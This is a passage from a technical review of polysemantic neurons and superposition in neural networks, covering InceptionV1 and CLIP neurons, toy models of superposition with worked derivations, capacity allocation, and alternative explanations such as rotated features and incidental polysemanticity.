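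Black and colleagues credit the supplement to this paper and *Feature Visualization* as perhaps the first works to identify neurons in image classifiers that respond to several unrelated features. The underwater neuron is a weak example of this because divers, turtles and sharks have something in common.

### The cat-and-car neuron

*Feature Visualization* has a clearer case in neuron 4e:55. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised a varied set of pictures for it, they got cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the opening article of the Circuits series about InceptionV1, describes the neuron as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

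In the article's terms, polysemantic neurons are multifaceted neurons that respond to unrelated cases. A neuron that detects dog heads from any angle is multifaceted but not polysemantic, and so is neuron 5a:9, which responds to many kinds of ball.

Olah and colleagues reject the idea that 4e:55 detects some overlooked property shared by cats and cars, because its optimised pictures contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle blend of them. AISafety.info, an educational site, explains that if the neuron detected sleekness, pictures that excite it should also include other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. This is a sensible test, but a small set of optimised pictures can't exclude every shared property, and researchers reopened the question in 2026.

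### What *Feature Visualization* showed about directions

Researchers often cite *Feature Visualization* for the claim that features line up with neurons only imperfectly. Its evidence is informal and consists of 4e:55, some brief remarks on other mixed neurons, and one sentence comparing neurons with random directions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert write that, in their experience, random directions "often seem interpretable, but at a lower rate than basis directions" (single neurons). They give no rates and no criterion for calling a direction interpretable, and they hand-picked interpretable random directions for their figure. The rotation experiment in Network Dissection agrees with their statement and is much better evidence for it.

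Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also tried combining neurons. Adding a neuron for black-and-white pictures to one for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic, so at least some combinations are meaningful. But this doesn't show that any direction represents cats without also representing cars. They said they had almost no idea how to select meaningful directions, or whether any directions were particularly meaningful.

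### The evidence for curve detectors

In 2020 it was still controversial whether even the apparently clean neurons were what they seemed. The Circuits researchers chose ten neurons in 3b as a test case. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels and prefers a different orientation. Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves:

1. Feature visualisation reliably produces curves, even with the term that rewards variety.
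2. The photographs that excite a neuron strongly contain curves in the expected orientation, and those that excite it moderately contain flatter or slightly rotated ones.
3. Artificial drawings of curves excite the neurons, while straight lines and sharp corners do not excite them strongly.
4. When a photograph of a curve is turned, one neuron's response fades as the response of the neuron for the next orientation grows.
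5. The incoming weights amount to a method for detecting curves. A neuron receives positive input from earlier curve detectors placed along the arc, and negative input from those with the opposite orientation.
6. The later neurons that rely on them detect things made of curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. Neurons with weights set by hand, following the same method, behave much like the originals. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, found a close match across a range of radii and orientations.

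The first four arguments are about what the neurons respond to. The last three are about how the network builds and uses these neurons, which makes it harder to attribute the responses to a coincidence in the pictures.

Cammarata also measured the purity of one of the neurons, 3b:379. He sorted more than 800 pictures by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated pictures, without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. The neuron's activations separated the groups well, and the pictures that activated it strongly were nearly always curves.

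Weak activations are harder to interpret. The neuron is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. Strong activations are so rare that the neuron would be barely active or silent for most of the pictures labelled as curves. Cammarata and colleagues attributed this at least partly to labelling errors. They also argued that frequency is the wrong measure of importance, and weighted each activation by its size, so that a hundred activations of strength 1 count as much as two of strength 50. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the neuron's total output.

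That leaves 45% for everything else, which is a lot for a clean neuron. But when the researchers traced which earlier neurons had caused the activation, they found faint curves in many of the pictures that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. They therefore claim only that any second function of the neuron would have to be rare. They also found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve can move the neuron's activation by several standard deviations.

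There was much less published evidence that 4e:55 is mixed, and it consisted mainly of optimised images and dataset examples. In 2021, the evidence that InceptionV1 contains clean neurons was stronger than the evidence that any particular neuron was irreducibly mixed.

### A car detector that feeds dog detectors

The most influential observation in *Zoom In* concerns a neuron in 4c that detects cars. It uses window and wheel detectors in the previous layer to respond to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Its output goes to a number of neurons in the next layer that seem mainly to detect dogs, where one would expect another car detector.

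Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", because the network had a clean car neuron and then spread the car feature over neurons that detect other things. Mixed neurons would be unsurprising if the network had never learned to tell cars from dogs. They called this spreading of features superposition, and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks and does little harm as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

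This order is good evidence that a feature can be mixed with others after the network has detected it cleanly, but weaker evidence about why. The weights show that the car signal enters the dog neurons, but *Zoom In* reports no test of whether later layers recover it or whether accuracy would fall without it. Chance could also explain part of the pattern. ImageNet has about a hundred kinds of dog, and the network has many neurons for them, so a car signal that spread to neurons at random would often reach dog detectors.

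Another circuit in the same article shows why merging alone does not make a neuron polysemantic. Over three layers, InceptionV1 keeps separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and each pathway inhibits the other. It then combines them in neurons that respond to both. As with the cars, clean detectors feed a neuron that responds to several cases. But the network can classify a dog's breed without information about which way the dog faces, while it still has to distinguish dogs from cars.

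Neurons that respond to unrelated things are a serious obstacle to interpreting the weights. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

### From clean early layers to mixed late ones

The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows the neurons of every block from 3a to 5b, and its short comments are the first account of how mixing changes with depth.

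| Block | Typical subjects | Comments on mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 3a, 3b | local textures | none |
| 4a to 4c | parts of objects, then wheels, palm trees and dogs on leads | none |
| 4d | dog snouts, primates, snake heads | some neurons begin to respond to unrelated concepts |
| 4e | turtle shells, cat fur | many respond to a single animal species or to several concepts, which usually look alike |
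| 5a | candles, balls, traffic lights | pictures are harder to interpret, but the concepts are often specific |
| 5b | mostly "nonsensical collages" | neurons no longer seem to match meaningful ideas |

The trend is clear at the two ends but uneven between them. Some of the mixtures in 4e also have an obvious visual basis. One neuron responds to satellite dishes and sombreros, which have similar shapes, and another to turtle shells and fretted instruments.

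In a later talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimated that the team understood around 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in early vision. The team treats the five layers up to 3b as early vision, and these contain 1,056 neurons. By that count, the team understood roughly 850 early neurons and about a quarter of the rest. However, a neuron that nobody understands is not necessarily polysemantic, and Olah lists the extent of polysemanticity as an open question in the same talk.

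Part of the trend may come from the difficulty of naming what late neurons detect. Neuron 4a:406 at first looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Its dataset examples showed the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues reinterpreted it as a detector for tilted circles. Other neurons in early vision were just as mysterious at first but turned out to detect boundaries between fine detail and smooth areas, which help show where an object ends and a blurred background begins. The right description may be even harder to find in later layers, where concepts are more abstract.

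Some late neurons look thoroughly mixed. Black and colleagues show one, 5a:233, that responds to both dog noses and metal poles, which fits the trend. It comes from the version of InceptionV1 in the software library PyTorch. Unlike the original network, that version includes batch normalisation, a step that rescales each neuron's values. The number 5a:233 therefore does not refer to the same neuron in the Circuits articles.

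### Neurons in CLIP

Some late layers are easier to interpret than 5b. CLIP is a model trained to match internet pictures with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network. They found that 76% were interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%), 18% were polysemantic with interpretable facets, and 6% remained unexplained.

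Goh and colleagues counted broad themes as single concepts. One CLIP neuron responds to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. OpenAI, which built CLIP, describes such neurons as extreme examples of multifaceted neurons, though a stricter judge might have called some of them polysemantic. OpenAI also noticed that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no neuron for the city. They suspected that a direction or some more complicated structure encoded the information.

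A later paper, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, describes each neuron by its effect on the model's output through later layers. It finds that neurons correspond to several concepts that are often unrelated, such as ships and cars. This need not conflict with the earlier, more favourable result, because a neuron whose top pictures share a theme can still push the output towards several things.

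All these verdicts depend on someone's judgement of which subjects are related. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, replace that judgement with a score. It multiplies three quantities, each calibrated against chance: how well the pictures that most activate a neuron separate into clusters, how well the clusters match labelled categories, and how different their meanings are according to CLIP. The score makes the judgement repeatable, but what counts as related still depends partly on associations CLIP learned from internet captions.

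## Superposition as the explanation, 2021 to 2022

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues had suggested that InceptionV1 saves neurons by spreading its car feature over neurons that also detect dogs. This is hard to test in InceptionV1, because nobody has a list of the features it represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues avoided the problem by defining the features themselves and training very small networks to store them.

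Elhage and colleagues explain imperfect alignment by two opposing forces. An activation function that acts on each neuron separately gives a layer a privileged basis, which encourages features to lie along neurons. A shortage of neurons works against this alignment. A layer with $m$ neurons has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to each other. If it represents more than $m$ features, some of their directions must overlap, and the features can't each have a neuron of their own. They call this superposition. It causes interference, in which one feature produces a false signal when another is read.

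In a large layer, the overlaps can be small because the number of directions that are all nearly at right angles to each other grows exponentially with $m$. But small overlaps add up when many features are present at once, so the hypothesis also requires features to be sparse, meaning absent from most inputs.

A neuron that responds to several features is not enough to establish superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires that each feature's direction overlap with another's and that a single decoder can still read all the features back with little error. Two features whose directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons fail the first requirement, even though both neurons respond to both features.

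### The model

The input $x$ stands for the activations of an imagined larger network that has one clean neuron for each of $n$ features. Each feature is present with probability $p$. Its value $x_i$ is then uniform between 0 and 1, and otherwise it is zero. The small network squeezes these $n$ values into $m$ hidden values and tries to recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

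Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction $W_i$ of feature $i$. The network uses the same directions for reading as for writing, so before the bias $b_i$ and the ReLU, its reading of feature $i$ is

$$W_i \cdot h = \lVert W_i \rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j.$$

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ for each feature:

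$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2\Big].$$

Without the ReLU, superposition never reduces the loss. The best linear network gives the $m$ most important features their own dimensions and outputs the mean of each of the others. ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, so when only one feature is present, negative interference with the others adds no error. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference, though it shrinks the true signals too. The remaining interference is mostly between features that occur together, which becomes rare as $p$ falls.

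Elhage and colleagues trained such a network on 20 features of decreasing importance with five hidden dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network stored the five most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest, as a linear network would. As the features became sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions while the most important kept their own, until at the highest sparsity all the features shared dimensions.

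### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case can be worked out by hand. Take two features of importance 1 and a single hidden dimension.

**Storing one feature.** With $W = (1, 0)$, the hidden value is $x_1$, and the network recovers the first feature exactly. Nothing about the second feature reaches the output, so the best the network can do is output a constant, supplied by the bias. The constant with the lowest squared error is the mean, $p/2$. The error left over is the variance of $x_2$. The square of a uniform value averages 1/3, so this is

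$$\mathbb{E}[x_2^2] - \mathbb{E}[x_2]^2 = \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}.$$

Setting $W = (1, -1)$ with zero bias stores both features. The hidden value is $x_1 - x_2$, and the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If only the first feature is present, at 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, and if only the second is present, at 0.8, they are 0 and 0.8. Both results are correct. Errors arise only when both features are present, which happens with probability $p^2$. With values of 0.8 and 0.3, the hidden value is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Each output is wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two values, so the squared error is twice the square of the smaller value.

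The smaller of two independent uniform values exceeds $t$ with probability $(1-t)^2$, so its density is $2(1-t)$, and its average square is

$$\int_0^1 2(1-t)\,t^2\,dt = \frac{2}{3} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

The total cost is therefore $p^2 \times 2 \times 1/6 = p^2/3$.

Sharing costs less when

$$\frac{p^2}{3} < \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}, \quad \text{that is, when } p < \frac{4}{7}.$$

At $p = 0.1$, sharing gives an error of about 0.003, while storing only one feature gives an error of about 0.031. When both features are always present, sharing gives four times as much error as storing one.

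The crossover depends on the second feature's importance. If that importance is $I$, no greater than 1, dropping the feature gives a loss of $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$ and sharing gives a loss of $(1+I)\,p^2/6$. Sharing gives the lower loss when $p < 4I/(2+5I)$. For a feature a tenth as important as the other, the crossover falls from 0.57 to 0.16, because sharing damages the important feature to represent a much less important one.

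### The phase change

Elhage and colleagues tested this account by training networks with two features and one dimension over a grid of values, varying the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and $p$ from 1 down to 0.01. The results fell into three regions, where the second feature was not represented, shared the dimension with the first, or had the dimension to itself. The boundaries between regions were mostly sharp. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change because the best weights jump from one solution to another where their loss curves cross.

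Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly, in a comment published with the paper. He found another solution, with weights near $(0.71, 0.71)$, when both features are important and often present. The network then stores a blend of the two features, and they can't be recovered separately. For equally important features, the loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$, the same as for storing one feature and guessing the mean of the other, so the crossover with $(1, -1)$ is still at 4/7. However, McGrath also found that the best weights can differ somewhat from these values, so the boundary for a trained network need not fall exactly at the 4/7 calculated for fixed solutions.

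The crossover also depends on how the features vary, and Elhage and colleagues call their choice of a uniform distribution arbitrary. In an example from Shi and colleagues, features are either on or off. Sharing then gives an expected squared error of $2p^2$ and guessing the mean gives $p - p^2$, so the crossover drops to 1/3. In the same example, the best linear readout of the shared dimension explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, but with a ReLU the share explained approaches 100% as $p$ falls.

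### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With more dimensions, there are more ways to share. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, and measured each feature's share of a dimension as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. The sum includes the feature itself, so a feature at right angles to all the others has a share of 1. The shares did not vary smoothly as the features became sparser. They clustered at a few fractions, each belonging to a regular arrangement of directions.

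| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

In a triangle, for example, the directions are 120 degrees apart and have inner products of −1/2. The denominator is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2, so the share is 2/3. Opposite pairs were the best arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. These shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, the problem of how charges that repel each other spread out over a sphere. They do so because, under simplifying assumptions, the interference term behaves like the energy of such charges.

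*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the triangle with colours. In its example, red, green and blue are directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so a dark red with red at 1/3 lands on the same point as a salmon with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3, and no decoder can tell the two apart. If at most two of the three colours are ever present, each point stands for only one mixture.

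The arrangements also depended on which features occurred together. Features that always appeared together got directions at right angles where there was room, and similar directions where there was not. With even less room, they merged into one. Features that never appeared together tended to get opposite directions. If image networks behave the same way, a mixed neuron should combine things that rarely appear in the same image. Cats and cars fit this prediction, but this is weak evidence because most pairs of subjects in ImageNet would fit it too.

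Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat shapes are partly a peculiarity of their model, but features also share dimensions in much larger models. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 present at once. Narrow networks dropped some features, and wide ones represented all of them. At every width they tested, the network represented more features than it had dimensions. The width needed to represent all the features grew roughly in proportion to the number present at once, apart from a logarithmic factor.

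### Putting a ReLU on the hidden layer

The model does not yet show whether features align with neurons, because its hidden layer is linear and its neurons are no more meaningful than any other directions. A single InceptionV1 neuron also could not represent two features as positive and negative values, because ReLU would set the negative values to zero and erase the second feature. Neuron 4e:55 instead responds positively to both cats and cars.

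Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx), \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

In this model, the neurons form a privileged basis, and each row of $W$ gives the weights from the features to one neuron. The researchers trained networks with five neurons on ten features of decreasing importance. These networks were hard to optimise, so the researchers trained 1,000 at each level of sparsity and kept the one with the lowest loss.

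| Probability that a feature is present | Monosemantic neurons | The other neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | none |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | two neurons carry three features |
| 0.15 | 2 | three neurons carry five features |
| 0.12 | 1 | four neurons carry six features |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | five neurons carry eight features |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | each feature activates a pair of neurons |

In the second row, the two mixed neurons encode three features. One feature activates both neurons, and each of the other two activates one neuron and suppresses the other. In the last row, all ten features fit because five neurons form exactly ten pairs. Even when features share neurons, they stay close to the neuron axes because each uses only a few neurons. This partial alignment is what one would expect if both forces were at work.

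Elhage and colleagues point out a serious weakness in this variant. The hidden ReLU does nothing useful for the task, and training bypasses it where possible. If the hidden layer has a bias, the network raises all the neurons above zero, where ReLU has no effect. Without a bias, the network can simulate one by averaging over many features.

They therefore tried a task that does need the ReLU, outputting the absolute value of each feature. The features ranged from −1 to 1, and the network used separate weights for reading and writing. Computing $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ takes two neurons per feature, so a network with 40 neurons can handle 20 features cleanly. They gave it 100 features of decreasing importance. All the neurons were monosemantic when features were present at least 30% of the time. At 10%, a few were slightly mixed. At 3%, a small number were highly mixed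 and carried unimportant features, while the important features still had clean neurons. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly mixed.

This toy result most closely resembles InceptionV1, with clean and mixed neurons in the same layer. Many neurons also had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activated such a neuron most would call it clean.

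Some of the mixed neurons shared features unevenly. A neuron might receive feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight 1/2, while the output weights are the reverse, 1/2 for A and 2 for B. Each feature then reaches its own output at its original strength. But B also adds a quarter of its strength to the output for A, and A adds four times its strength to the output for B. When A is present, a second neuron strongly inhibits the output for B, and the final ReLU sets that output to zero.

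Later experiments suggest that networks share neurons among features less readily when they have to compute something than when they only have to store values. Shi and colleagues review a dispute over whether networks with 50 ReLU neurons use superposition when trained to apply ReLU to 100 sparse features. Braun and colleagues (2025) found a lower loss than a network could reach by handling 50 features perfectly and dropping the rest, and took this as evidence of superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to an unintended linear mixture in the target, and it disappeared when they removed the mixture. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the clean target. With squared error, the network again handled half the features and dropped the others. With a loss that penalized large errors more heavily, it shared neurons among all the features. Neurons were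 equally scarce in both cases, so the loss function can determine whether scarcity leads to sharing.

### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, asked why some features get a whole dimension, some a fraction and some nothing. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

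which is algebraically the same as $D_i$ above. Each capacity lies between 0 and 1, and together they can't exceed the number of dimensions. Training can then be seen as dividing a fixed budget.

If two features both have fractional shares, a little extra capacity must lower the loss by the same amount for each. Otherwise, moving capacity from one to the other would lower the loss further. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would still lower the loss by more than this common rate when its share reaches 1. It gets nothing if even the first bit of capacity would lower the loss by less. Sharing therefore requires diminishing returns. If each further bit of capacity lowers the loss by more than the last, the best division gives each feature either a full dimension or nothing.

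To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues analysed a network that computes a weighted sum of squares, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The features are independent and scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With the best bias, the expected loss is

$$(\kappa - 1)\sum_i \big(\lVert W_i \rVert^2 - v_i\big)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2.$$

The first sum is the loss from getting the features' own contributions wrong, and the second is the loss from interference. $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, the average of $x_i^4$. It is high for sparse features, because a feature that is usually zero must be large when it is nonzero to keep the variance at 1. When the kurtosis is high, interference adds little to the loss compared with neglecting a feature.

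When the kurtosis $\kappa$ is at most 3, the most important features each get their own dimension and the others get none. When $\kappa$ is above 3, features share dimensions if their importance lies between $2\lambda/(\kappa - 1)$ and $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the importance at which a feature gets a full dimension. For features that are present with probability $p$ and uniformly distributed around zero when present, $\kappa = 9/(5p)$, so sharing is possible when $p$ is below 0.6. At $p = 0.1$, the kurtosis is 18, and every feature whose importance is between 12% and 100% of $\lambda$ shares dimensions.

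Both toy models represent the most important features separately, represent moderately important ones in shared dimensions, and ignore the least important. In the model of Elhage and colleagues, the features that share dimensions often form small groups that don't interfere with each other, so with suitable axes, each neuron mixes only a few features. But in the quadratic model, these features all form one large group, and each neuron mixes many of them whatever the axes. Scherlis and colleagues conclude that the architecture affects how much neurons mix features.

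Capacity does not measure neuron alignment, however. Rotating $W$ changes neither any $C_i$ nor the output of the quadratic model, because the model sums the squares of all its neurons. A feature with a capacity of 1 is free of interference but may still be spread over many neurons. Scherlis and colleagues name such rotated features as a separate cause of polysemanticity but did not study them.

### From toy networks to image networks

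The toy results show that training can produce superposition, in networks where we can compare the weights with the true features. They also show that a single mechanism can produce both clean and mixed neurons in the same layer. Ivanitskiy and colleagues have since proved that, for on/off features, a readout of the same form with suitably spread directions almost always identifies which features are present. This holds when the average number present is at most on the order of $m/\log n$.

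Elhage and colleagues compared their toy models with a real network, InceptionV1, where polysemantic neurons become more common with depth. This is consistent with the toy models, which predict more mixing for rarer features, because high-level features such as floppy ears are presumably rarer than edges. But Elhage and colleagues did not measure how rare the features are.

The superposition explanation assumes that the features said to share neurons are directions, though it doesn't require this of every concept in the network. Some representations seem to have a different form. Shi and colleagues cite language models that place the days of the week around a circle in a two-dimensional space. InceptionV1's ten curve neurons raise a similar problem. They might represent ten features or a single continuous quantity, the curve's orientation, and the choice affects any comparison between the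 number of features and the number of neurons.

Superposition also requires more useful features than neurons. Elhage and colleagues find this plausible because the world contains so many things worth detecting, but a network trained on ImageNet needs only the features that help it choose among 1,000 labels. The toy networks, by contrast, were trained to reproduce every feature they received. The best evidence from an image network is indirect. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet, it gained many distinct detectors, up to a point, as one would expect if the original had too few neurons for its useful features.

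Sparsity is easier to believe, since most positions in most photographs contain no dog's head. Measuring it properly would again require knowing the features. Even an exact value of $p$ would not predict how mixed a layer should be, because the toy models differ from one another at the same $p$. When $p$ is about 0.1, the best networks with ten features and five neurons have at most one clean neuron, while nearly all the neurons in the absolute-value network are clean.

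Under competing explanations, such as chance in the starting weights, mixed neurons would arise even if a network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network.

Researchers have indirectly tested on an image network the prediction that superposition could help to explain adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes that make a network fail. An attacker could slightly activate many overlapping features so that their interference adds up on one target. In the toy model, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that training toy networks to resist attacks also reduced superposition. They then compared ordinary and attack-resistant versions of ResNet18,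 trained on ImageNet. They could not measure superposition there directly, so they used the error of sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations as sums of a few learned directions. At the same sparsity, the error was lower for the resistant networks. Gorton and Lewis interpreted this as less superposition and could think of no other cause, but Shi and colleagues object that nobody has ruled out other influences on the error. They also cite Bereska and colleagues (2025), who estimated the number of features differently and found that it can rise as networks become more resistant.

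## Explanations that need no shortage of neurons, 2022 to 2024

A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is polysemantic. One possible explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Superposition makes some polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but they can also arise without it. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* notes that many researchers and grantmakers treat the two as the same thing, and it describes three other ways polysemantic neurons can arise: the features may be at right angles to each other but not line up with individual neurons, the network may represent features non-linearly, or it may compute its output without separate features at all.

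### Features rotated off the neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, cats and cars. A picture with neither gives the activation vector (1, 2). A cat adds (2, 1), and a car adds (1, −2).

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 2 |
| cat | 3 | 3 |
| car | 2 | 0 |
| cat and car | 4 | 1 |

Neuron 1 rises for both cats and cars, so it looks polysemantic. But the cat direction (2, 1) and the car direction (1, −2) are at right angles, because 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0, so neither feature interferes with the other. Subtracting (1, 2) from the activation vector, taking the inner product with (2, 1) and dividing by 5 gives 1 for both pictures with a cat and 0 for the other two.

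The example works only because neuron 2 falls when a car appears. If two features both raise the same neuron, their directions can be at right angles only if some other neuron rises for one feature and falls for the other. After a ReLU, a neuron can fall only if it was already active. One could therefore test a neuron like 4e:55, InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron, by measuring how the layer's activation vector changes when a cat appears and when a car appears, then taking the inner product of the two changes. A clearly positive result would rule out rotation as the full explanation. It would not establish superposition, though. As Shi and colleagues explain, to claim that a layer holds more features than neurons, one must show that more features than neurons can be recovered.

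ReLU gives the network some reason to keep features on the neuron axes, so rotation needs its own explanation. The post offers three, and its author finds it most plausible that training often stops at a solution that is good but not the best. The author trained small networks on tasks such as computing the absolute values of sparse inputs. The networks had enough neurons for a clean solution but consistently got stuck at a low, non-zero loss. Much wider networks reached zero loss, but their neurons were still mixed.

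Even without a shortage of neurons, a neuron is more likely to mix features that are rare, because mixing two features mainly causes errors when both are present. The toy models of superposition also predict more mixing where features are rarer, so finding that pattern can't by itself show whether a shortage of neurons caused it.

Features that often occur together may also share a neuron. Image datasets contain correlations that people easily overlook, such as those caused by camera artefacts. The author doubts that co-occurrence explains the clearest cases, where the subjects are almost certainly unrelated.

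Finally, the computation itself may call for a mixture. The product of two numbers can be written as

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}.$$

A network with four ReLU neurons, trained to multiply two independent numbers, learned an approximation of this formula. Its neurons respond to sums and differences of the inputs, so they look mixed even though the network has more neurons than inputs. Alternatively, $x+y$ and $x-y$ may be the real features, and the neurons only look mixed to someone who expected $x$ and $y$. One could check this in a trained network by testing whether later layers use the sum itself or first separate it into its parts.

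### Codes without feature directions

A network could also distinguish features by the strength of an activation rather than by its direction. Suppose a neuron outputs $h = 1$ for a cat, 5 for a car and 0 for anything else. The next layer can detect cats by computing

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h-2),$$

which is 1 when $h = 1$ and 0 when $h$ is 0 or 5. It can detect cars with $\mathrm{ReLU}(h-4)$. The neuron responds to both subjects, but they differ only in strength, so no direction separates them. Sorting photographs by activation would reveal such a code, because cats would fall in one range and cars in another. In superposition, both subjects can appear at any strength, and the other neurons distinguish them.

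More radically, a network could work like a look-up table. Three on/off neurons can give each of eight memorised pictures its own code, from 000 to 111. Each neuron is then active for four pictures, which may have nothing in common. The post mentions mathematical constructions that store labels in a similar way, but its author doubts that training would produce them, partly because they often need exponentially large or small weights. Nothing in a look-up table would also make it treat a new photograph of a cat like the ones it has memorised, so a neuron that responds consistently to unfamiliar cats and cars is probably not part of a look-up table.

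The author had no concrete example of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and thought superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity seen in practice.

### Collisions at the start of training

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, worked out how chance can produce mixed neurons. Before training, the weights are random, so one neuron responds to dogs slightly more than the others. Training strengthens this response. If training also favours having few neurons active, that neuron eventually represents dogs by itself. The same neuron may also have started out with the strongest response to aeroplanes, in which case it can end up representing both, even if other neurons remain unused.

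Their model resembles the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, but has no bias and at least as many neurons ($m$) as features ($n$). Its output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x)$, and $W_i$ is again the direction of feature $i$. Every training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. A penalty on the size of the hidden activations favours using few neurons. The loss is

$$L = \sum_i \Big[(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)^2 + \lambda \lVert W_i \rVert_1\Big],$$

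where $\lVert W_i \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in $W_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term pushes each direction towards length 1. The second penalises positive overlap between features, and the third pushes every weight towards zero.

Without interference, and up to a constant factor, a non-zero weight $w$ of feature $i$ grows in size at the rate

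$$(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)\,|w| - \lambda.$$

A weight therefore grows if its size is above the threshold $\lambda / (1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)$ and shrinks if it is below. With $\lambda = 0.02$ and a squared length $\lVert W_i \rVert^2$ of 0.9, the threshold is 0.2, so a weight of 0.3 grows while a weight of 0.1 shrinks. When the squared length reaches 0.95, the threshold rises to 0.4 and the weight of 0.3 starts to shrink too. This continues until each feature has only one large weight, usually the one that was largest at the start.

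Any two features have a probability of $1/m$ of starting with the same strongest neuron. What happens next depends on the signs of their weights:

- If the signs differ, the features' inner product is negative. The output ReLU removes the negative interference, so sharing costs nothing, and both features keep the neuron.
- If the signs match, each feature produces a false signal in the other's output. Training then shrinks the weights until one or both features lose the neuron.

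There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \times \frac{1}{m} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

With 256 features, the formula gives about 64 mixed neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and four in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features at widths across this range, and the number of mixed neurons followed the formula fairly closely. Bringing the expected number below one would take more than 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature, whereas one neuron per feature is enough to end a shortage of neurons.

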